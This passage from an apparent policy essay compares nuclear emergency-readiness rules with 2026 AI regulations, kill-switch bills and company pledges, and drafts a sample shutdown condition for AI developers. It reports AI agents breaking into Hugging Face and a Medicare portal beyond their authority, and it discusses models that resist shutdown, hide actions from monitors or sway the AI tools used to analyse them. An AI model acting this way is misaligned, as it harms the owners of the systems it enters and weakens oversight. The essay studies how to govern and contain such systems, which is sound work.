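A drafter can treat officials' willingness to help separately from their ability to do so. It is reasonable to presume that officials will want to help, but their ability should need proof. If they will not supply it, the applicant has to show, in an exercise that leaves them out, that someone else could do their work. The company would then need enough trained people to staff every traffic post within the required time. This demands more of the applicant than a presumption would, but it does not let a county block the plant simply by refusing to take part. Where the law allows only police to close a road, company employees cannot replace them,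 so the state or federal government would have to supply people with that authority before the plant passed the hold point.

### After the licence

An unlicensed plant stays idle until the NRC makes a finding, but a licensed plant keeps running until the NRC makes one, so delay after licensing helps the operator. The operator may change its emergency plan without permission if the plan stays as effective and still meets the standards, but it needs approval for a change that would weaken the plan. The exercises every two years test whether the response has deteriorated.

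If the NRC finds that preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance, the operator has four months to correct the deficiencies. The period starts with that finding, so it does not include the weeks or months the NRC may spend deciding whether an exercise was bad enough to justify it. If the deficiencies are not corrected in time, the commissioners decide whether to shut down the reactor or take some other enforcement action. The operator can make the same arguments as a licence applicant, for instance that the deficiencies are minor.

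The NRC used this procedure at Indian Point, a plant on the Hudson River north of New York City. It started the four-month period in 1982 after FEMA reported serious gaps in off-site preparedness. Rockland County, across the river, had withdrawn from the joint planning, and nobody could be sure that bus drivers in Westchester County would turn up. In May 1983, well after the four months had passed, the commissioners threatened to close both reactors in June unless the gaps were filled. New York State, which evidently acted only once there was a closing date, offered its own staff to stand in for Rockland's. In June the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to let the reactors continue.

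A grace period can be reasonable on the figures in the earlier invented example, where a plant's delay costs $30 million a month and a prepared response averts 10 percent of a $100 billion loss. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 a year, running unprepared for four months adds an expected loss of $33 million, while shutting down for those months costs $120 million. Leaving the fault for ten years adds an expected loss of about $1 billion, so the grace period should be short and its end enforced. This calculation assumes that the fault does not also make an accident more likely, so a plant should not get four months if an exercise shows that its control-room crew cannot recognise an accident.

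Local governments can also withdraw from emergency planning after a plant is licensed. The 1990 staff draft proposed applying the presumption of cooperation to running plants, so that a county's withdrawal alone could not easily close one. This would protect customers from losing electricity because of a political dispute. It would also make it easier for the NRC not to act while trained county staff left and their replacements never learned the plan.

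A licence could instead require the reactor to drop to 5 percent power when the correction period ends, unless the commissioners vote in public to let it continue and give their reasons. The commissioners could still keep a plant running through a winter power shortage. But delay would hurt the operator, as it did before it had the licence, and commissioners who voted to excuse a fault would be on record as having done so.

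## What AI rules and company commitments now require

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to show, before releasing a general-purpose AI model, that it could handle an emergency. Several laws require developers to write down how they would respond, or to report afterwards what went wrong. A bill in Congress would require the largest companies to keep a working means of shutting down their models, but not to prove before release that it works.

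The table uses the same five questions to compare rules and proposals for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

| Instrument and status | Does anything wait for it? | Must response capability exist? | Must it be demonstrated? | Does an outsider check? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable models (in force) | Release waits for the company's own risk decision | Incident handling, but no shutdown standard | No | Often, under the code; the Commission can also evaluate models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or recall |
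| California SB 53 (in force) | A public report must be ready by release | The company describes its response | No | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) | No | No | No | They organise outside checks without imposing them | No bar on release |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No permit | Written procedures | No | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
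| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No permit | No set shutdown standard | No rehearsal | Annual independent audit | Civil penalties |
| China's AI and cybersecurity rules (in force) | Many public services wait for a government filing | Emergency plans | Drills for critical infrastructure | Government reviewers | Refusal or suspension |
| US federal framework (voluntary, unpublished) | In practice, one release did | Unknown | Unknown | Officials, before release | Unknown; export controls removed two models |
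| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Internal controls | No published test | An auditor the company hires | No legal penalty |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill in committee) | No | Yes | Not before an emergency | Federal officials, after an order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| California's November proposals (not law) | Not clearly | Yes | Yes | Licensed organisations | The state could order a shutdown |

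### Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model qualifies if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

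Under the code, a company decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and holds back or restricts the model if it is not. This is somewhat like a hold point, except that the company writes the criteria and judges whether it has met them. It sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which does not issue a permit. For many models, the company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

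The code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines help the Commission learn about an accident but do much less to help anyone contain it. The code does not require developers to rehearse a shutdown in front of outside observers.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers and demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that has never practised a recall might have to learn how to do it after the Commission demands one.

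European law comes closer to a readiness condition for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. People overseeing such a system must be able to halt it safely, for example with a stop button. Before selling the system, the provider must complete an assessment, which in most cases it carries out itself. The rule applies to a particular product, so compliance would show that an employer can switch off its screening tool, but not that a developer can withdraw the model it runs on. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

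### California, New York and Illinois

California nearly adopted a real hold point in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Two years later he ordered a panel to study the same idea, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reported.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it would respond to a serious incident. It must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes the state's requirements as largely public reporting. In the terms used for reactors, SB 53 establishes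 only that a plan exists. The company must also follow its own framework, which is easier if the framework is vague.

Newsom signed two more laws in 2026 to create a supply of qualified checkers. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Neither law requires developers to have their models checked, so the state's advisers later recommended compulsory checks.

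Their report, published in November, comes closer to a readiness condition than any other American proposal. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. The state would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill. It might also assign evaluations itself instead of letting developers choose their evaluators. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. State assignment would address the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed in factory audits. The proposal would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48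 hours.

Under a California proposal, state officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and revise its guidance.

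The California proposal is not yet law. Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. The published summaries don't specify when a developer would have to demonstrate a shutdown. The requirement would be a hold point if the demonstration had to come before release, or an inspection if it took place once a year.

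New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires written safety procedures, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version appears to have dropped that prohibition, the only provision that could have delayed a release.

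Illinois's SB 315 provides for an annual independent audit starting in 2028, which California and New York leave optional. An annual audit does not delay the release of any particular model, and a developer that releases several models a year may have replaced one before the auditor examines it. The audit would be more useful for checking arrangements that carry over from one model to the next, such as who has the authority to order a shutdown at night.

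### China

In China, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities, in practice before launch. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, so a developer can pass without showing that it could contain a dangerous model.

China covers emergency response in separate rules. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security among the risks authorities should prepare for. The cybersecurity law requires companies that run networks to have plans for security incidents, and operators of critical infrastructure must also hold regular drills. China therefore has both a hold point and a duty to prepare for emergencies, but it does not require a successful drill before a model is released.

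### Permission without published criteria

The US has no general federal AI law, yet in June 2026 the federal government took two models off the market and delayed a third. This began in April, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set deadlines for agencies to strengthen their cybersecurity (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026) and led to a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

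Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarises Alan Rozenshtein's view, published in Lawfare, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal standard for using it.

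The order also inadvertently tested Anthropic's shutdown capability. The company could block all of a model's users but not just some of them, so a restriction aimed at foreigners also blocked American customers. A developer that can only shut a model down for everyone may hesitate to do so when the danger is limited.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

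Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public may have it. Its author, Adam Conner, says the framework is voluntary in name only because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. With no published rules, officials could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, without anyone outside finding out.

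The administration responds that it has created no licence. The June order disclaims creating one, the framework is voluntary, and the vice president has publicly praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This may be legally correct. The disclaimer limits only what one section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under a different law.

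For a developer, though, the legal distinction matters less than whether it can find out what to prepare. The owners of Shoreham could read the NRC's planning standards, dispute an exercise at a hearing and appeal against the result. OpenAI had no published standard to work towards before 26 June. Conner's evidence is still limited for a claim about a whole system, since it is mainly one order and one request within a month, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government may also have good reason to keep secret what it learns about a model's hacking ability, but it could still publish its criteria. Players in a nuclear exercise likewise know the grading standards but not the scenario.

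### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no legal force, though the White House was considering whether to give it some (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

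Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by that date.

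The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards are due, and the board may review compliance with rules that are only a few days old. The timetable at least gives outsiders something to check in the new year. The measures the White House has described also concern prevention, such as monitoring whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. This monitoring could raise the alarm, but the published milestones do not include a demonstration that anyone can then stop the model.

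### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal on emergency response is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to an AI system that a company offers to others if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

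Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to write a rule obliging each covered company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider graduated responses, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The text requires the department only to consider throttling, though the sponsors present the ability to throttle a model as a requirement. Anthropic's trouble in June is a good argument for making that ability compulsory.

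A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, a model hiding what it is doing from a monitoring system, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a wider category of loss of control. Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its operating records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had carried out the order.

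After an order, officials would verify compliance through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic review, so an emergency might be the first real test of a company's shutdown capability. The department could use its general powers to investigate and demand documents earlier, and it might write a testing duty into its rule, but the bill requires neither. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency might also escape a penalty, because a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery.

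The timing has other gaps. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, so a report could arrive long after an order would have been useful, and officials would need another way to learn of the incident. The voluntary standards for how to shut a system down are due 180 days after enactment, 90 days later than the rule requiring companies to be able to do it.

Fines would reach up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the lower maximum fine would exceed its daily AI revenue. A hypothetical company with $50 billion a year in AI revenue earns about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the maximum daily fine for refusing to switch off its system. The fine alone would be a weak deterrent for a company that size, and the government would have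 to rely on its power to ask a court to intervene.

A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. Unlike California's proposal, the bill would not require the department to lift the order once the danger has passed.

It would also not cover much of what happens before release. Anadolu Agency points out that the emergency provisions generally concern conduct outside structured testing, but the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models began inside a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a test to be "controlled", and the government could argue that a test no longer is once the model has got out. That argument would not extend the provisions to a model the company had never offered to anyone else.

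The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected caucus chair, wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Without a vote by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

Two other bills could change these requirements. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws alone. Of the two, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a licence. Advanced models would need approval from a new federal department before deployment (Tom's Guide's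 *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*), and development would stop until that department had its staff and rules in place (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). This bill too remains in committee.

### The argument over a mandatory off switch

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act point out that no federal law requires developers to be able to shut their models down. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors call the use of export law against Anthropic awkward and offer a clear authority and process instead. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go fast, and expects companies that can control their systems to win customers in riskier markets. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported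 a requirement of this kind, though the poll doesn't show whether this bill would make a shutdown work.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government was very unlikely to be able to use an AI kill-switch law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. He also fears that officials would misuse the power to switch off an information technology, which raises First Amendment free-speech questions, and that the law would burden American developers but not their Chinese rivals.

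His point about speed is strong against the emergency order, given the consultations and the 15-day reporting period. It is weaker against the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, because a company's own engineers could use that within minutes without waiting for a federal order. The worry about a low minimum depends on what companies do now. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI laboratories already have ways of pulling the plug, and that the rules may need to make them mandatory (The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026)). If he is right, the duty would add little cost, and most of its value would come from having someone confirm that the shutdown works, which the bill leaves until after an emergency.

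On competition, the bill is not limited to American companies, but Thierer is right that the department would struggle to enforce an order on servers in China. The power to issue orders could also be misused. Proportionality and court review offer some protection, but the target of an order would already have lost its users by the time a judge ruled.

Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The Kill Switch Act gives this power to the homeland security secretary but is much vaguer about when it can be used. Its definition of loss of control includes any case outside testing in which a covered model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. A model that rewrote a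 file without being asked might qualify. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, but an official with a grudge against a company could usually find an incident to cite.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would itself create the danger. A single switch in a government building would attract attackers, but the bill leaves the controls with each company, which would still have to guard them against intruders and its own models.

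### What companies have promised

Companies can impose hold points on themselves, and Anthropic had the best-known one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if it did not have the safeguards ready that a model's capabilities required. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, and would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

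The argument for Anthropic's change to its policy is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on. That is a fair point about a voluntary pause, and it is also a reason to prefer a legal condition that binds every developer at once, because then nobody gains from ignoring it. A self-imposed condition is also weaker evidence than a legal one, because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did, while a reactor's owner cannot rewrite the 5 percent limit when a competitor is about to start up.

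In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access to frontier models as employees. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could watch a shutdown drill, read the original logs and notice if the company quietly dropped an inconvenient test. Gary McGraw, a security researcher, dismissed the idea, comparing it to asking members of a cult to report on the cult. He would rather companies disclosed their models' architecture, training data and testing.

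McGraw's objection recalls the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator but answered to Boeing's managers. Embedded evaluators would start as outsiders but may not stay independent if the company can end their access or hire them. The NRC also gives its inspectors close access by stationing them at nuclear plants full time, but it pays them itself and reassigns them after some years. The AI companies' pledges would be stronger with comparable terms, above all a right for evaluators to report to a public authority without the company's consent.

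In September, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before continuing a major training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This would put the hold point earlier than any law in the table does, when a model can already do harm even though no customer has used it. It would also suit training, which takes weeks or months, because a developer could stop at set capability levels, as a reactor stops at 5 percent power.

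But a developer can base a safety case entirely on prevention, for instance by arguing that the model lacks a dangerous skill or cannot leave its test environment. A safety case would work as a readiness condition only if the developer also had to show what it would do if that argument proved wrong, and if someone other than the developer decided whether training could resume.

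## Drafting and testing a readiness condition for an AI developer

When a safety case fails, the developer's required response depends on what went wrong. People may discover after release that a model gives dangerous help, such as with making a biological weapon. Someone may steal a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. An agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, may exceed the authority its developer gave it.

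A developer that runs a model on its own service can cut off a dangerous use within minutes, but it cannot take back stolen weights. The developer can also stop a stray agent after finding it, though only the owners of the systems the agent entered can repair them.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines similar emergencies from the US government's side. It recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, auditors stationed inside companies as resident inspectors are at nuclear plants, a dedicated response unit and regular drills. In its scenario of a company losing control of a model, the government spends the first 48 hours halting the model's development, securing its weights and bringing experts together. For theft, it puts most of the effort into prevention, because nobody can recall weights that have spread. A readiness condition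 can therefore do little about a completed theft. It can test how quickly a developer detects and stops an unusual data transfer, but should leave the rest of theft prevention to security rules.

### What the developer can do by itself

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) has the most usable list of responses. It covers models that customers reach through the developer's own service and excludes models whose weights are already public. The table adapts its list.

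| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block some users, or keep only an approved list | A few accounts cause the harm | Attackers open new accounts or hijack approved ones |
| Slow the service | The harm depends on speed or volume | The harm continues at a lower rate |
| Disable a function or filter its output | One skill is dangerous | Users find a way round the filter |
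| Cut access to tools such as web browsing | An agent is acting on outside systems | Programs it has already started elsewhere keep running |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A recent change caused the fault | The earlier version has the same fault |
| Shut the model down | The cause is unknown or the danger is severe | Everyone who depends on the model loses it |

In one hypothetical case, attackers defeat the filters on a powerful model and it starts giving out instructions for a dangerous virus. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but cuts off everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A developer that had practised only the partial restriction would have to improvise the full shutdown.

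O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks in advance with customers whose services protect lives. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. Without one, the person on duty has to weigh a possible catastrophe against a certain interruption at a hospital, and may wait too long. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few businesses depended on either. Anthropic's forced withdrawal of two models in June 2026 affected far more people.

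Someone must also have the power to decide. Software can act on its own when a person would be too slow, for example by blocking a pathogen design before it reaches the user. Staff also need the power to act without an alarm, since no list of triggers will cover every failure. O'Brien and colleagues point to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop production.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental loss of control from cases where an AI system intentionally undermines its operators. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. For a hostile system, it recommends measures that someone deliberately authorises and keeps in place until checks show the threat has gone. The person on duty will seldom know at first which kind of incident it is. It seems safer to let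 the automatic halt trip in both cases and require a deliberate, evidence-based decision to restart, because lifting the restrictions too early would leave the developer facing the same threat.

### What only other people can do

After a developer has stopped an agent, the owner of each system the agent entered has to fix the security flaw it used and look for altered files. A cloud company may have to switch off computers that it rents to the developer. If a user has obtained the design of a pathogen, the police and public health authorities have to take over. All of them need the developer to tell them what happened.

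*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' safety policies neglect this side of the response. A company pays for standby capacity alone but everyone benefits, so it tends to buy too little. Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a common set of scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. A company that failed to act on its own trigger might forfeit a bond.

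These filings would still have the weaknesses of any untested plan. But a reviewer who compared them could find mismatches that can't be seen in either one alone, such as a developer that plans to send warnings by email and an agency that plans to check its inbox once a day.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, also calls for emergency channels between companies and governments, national crisis units, and emergency powers that take effect when preset triggers are met and remain subject to the courts. It recommends table-top exercises, in which officials talk through a scenario. These are inexpensive and good at exposing disagreements about who is in charge, but they don't show how fast a shutdown works.

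Some writing on AI emergency preparedness is mostly about prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes its focus as more like fire-resistant building codes than fire escapes. Chinese guidelines divide emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and the company policies the paper recommends fit the first two. A drafter who borrowed those policies would still have to write the part about response.

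### How long the 2026 incidents took

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. The agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Even a perfect off switch would have helped little while nobody who could use it understood what the agents were doing.

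How slow the response was depends on when timing starts. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents communicated unexpectedly in May and caused an outage in early July. Nuclear crews are timed from when the signs of an emergency become available. By that standard, OpenAI took roughly two weeks to respond if the outage was the first sign, or about two months if the unexpected messages were. A readiness condition should specify beforehand whether such messages count as a sign of an emergency, since this is open to argument.

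The other incident did much less harm. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is useful because the government later released its emails. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, with times in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

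| Event | When | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's security staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | Almost 36 hours |
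| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 4 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that 84 days passed between the access and the email, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from the American date, 18 June, to the Australian date, 10 September, but the gap is about 83 days in a single time zone. The difference hardly matters here, but a condition with limits in minutes should specify which time zone applies.

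Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that OpenAI had meant to finish investigating before it sent the agencies a full report, and that it conceded it should have shared its early findings sooner. The post links to the company's statement. Wanting to be accurate is a fair reason to delay a full report but a poor reason to delay a first warning, which needed only to name the page and advise the agency to take it down.

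The agency lost time too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which the minister responsible said was prone to hoaxes and checked once a day. Because a deadline for sending a warning would not have fixed this, the developer and the authorities need to agree beforehand on a channel staffed by someone who can tell a genuine warning from a hoax.

Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, which is understandable while the vulnerability is still open. A condition should therefore set separate deadlines for warning the victim and for telling the public, so that a dispute about publicity can't delay the warning.

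### What outside investigators could see

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigate on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their account. The team spent six days there and studied how roughly 700 agents had coordinated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

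The Indian Express reported that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to the week of the attack. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months, but in less depth. The earlier weeks matter more for judging readiness, because a detailed outside account of them could show when each warning sign appeared, who saw it and why nobody stopped the agents.

The researchers also used AI models to help analyse what the agents had done. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". Anyone timing an emergency response should take the times from the original logs rather than from an AI system's summary.

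METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation of serious incidents, or at least review it in depth. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would help explain why the agents misbehaved. Investigators would also need the company's alerts, staff messages and duty rosters to judge its response.

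METR and Redwood had deeper access in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, when they examined how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. A developer might still stop an unmonitored agent by shutting down everything at once, but it would be less likely to know that it needed to and would find it harder to confirm that the agent had stopped.

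### Why minutes matter

Suppose 1,000 agents each make six outside actions a minute, such as sending a request to another company's server. In 15 minutes they make

1,000 × 6 × 15 = 90,000 actions

and in an hour they make 360,000. No human team could review them as they happened.

These rates are invented, and the Hugging Face attack was much slower. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 attacker actions over several days, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. Spread evenly over three days, that is about four a minute across all the agents, so stopping them 15 minutes earlier would have prevented about 60 actions. Slow detection allowed far more. A condition that required an instant shutdown but set no time limit on detection would have missed the larger problem. It would also be unwise to assume that the next incident will be as slow, because a developer can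 run more agents, and faster ones.

The stop also has to reach every agent. If N is the number of agents, a the actions each makes in a minute, t the minutes until the stop, c the share of agents it reaches and u the minutes until someone finds the rest, then

total actions = N × a × t + (1 − c) × N × a × u

If the stop reaches 990 of the 1,000 agents, the other ten together still make 60 actions a minute, or 86,400 in a day. That is nearly as many as the whole group made in the first 15 minutes.

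### A sample condition

The draft below and all its numbers are illustrative. Nobody has shown that a developer could meet these limits, and a regulator should run trials before setting its own.

1. *Scope.* This condition applies to every model the developer runs, for customers or internally, that can act on systems the developer does not own.
2. *Hold point.* Until it has passed the test, the developer may not offer a new model to customers as an agent, or run more than 20 agents at once with access to outside systems.
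3. *Performance.* The developer must meet every limit in the table, at any hour of any day.
4. *Authority.* At least two people on each shift must be able to order a full stop without asking anyone. The developer may not penalise them for a stop ordered in good faith.
5. *Restart.* After a stop, a senior officer who does not run the product must record what caused the incident and what evidence shows that the danger has passed.
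6. *Expiry.* A pass lasts 12 months, or until the developer makes a major change.
7. *Failure.* A developer that misses a limit must return to 20 agents, and stop offering the model as an agent, until it passes a new test with a different scenario.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The first log entry that shows an agent outside its authority | A person on duty receives the alert | 5 minutes |
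| Decide | The alert | Someone with authority orders a response | 5 minutes |
| Stop | The order | The last outside action by the agents it reaches | 5 minutes |
| Complete the stop | The end of the stop period | The developer has found and stopped every remaining agent | At most 1 in 1,000 still active at the start; none after an hour |
| Notify | The order | A person at the national cyber agency, and at each known victim, confirms receipt | 1 hour |

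The time limits for detecting, deciding and stopping add up to the 15 minutes in the example above. A developer could be allowed to divide the 15 minutes among the three steps as it chooses, since a company with automatic stops may need no time to decide. But separate limits are more useful after a failure, because they show whether the fault lay with the monitoring software, the staff or the controls.

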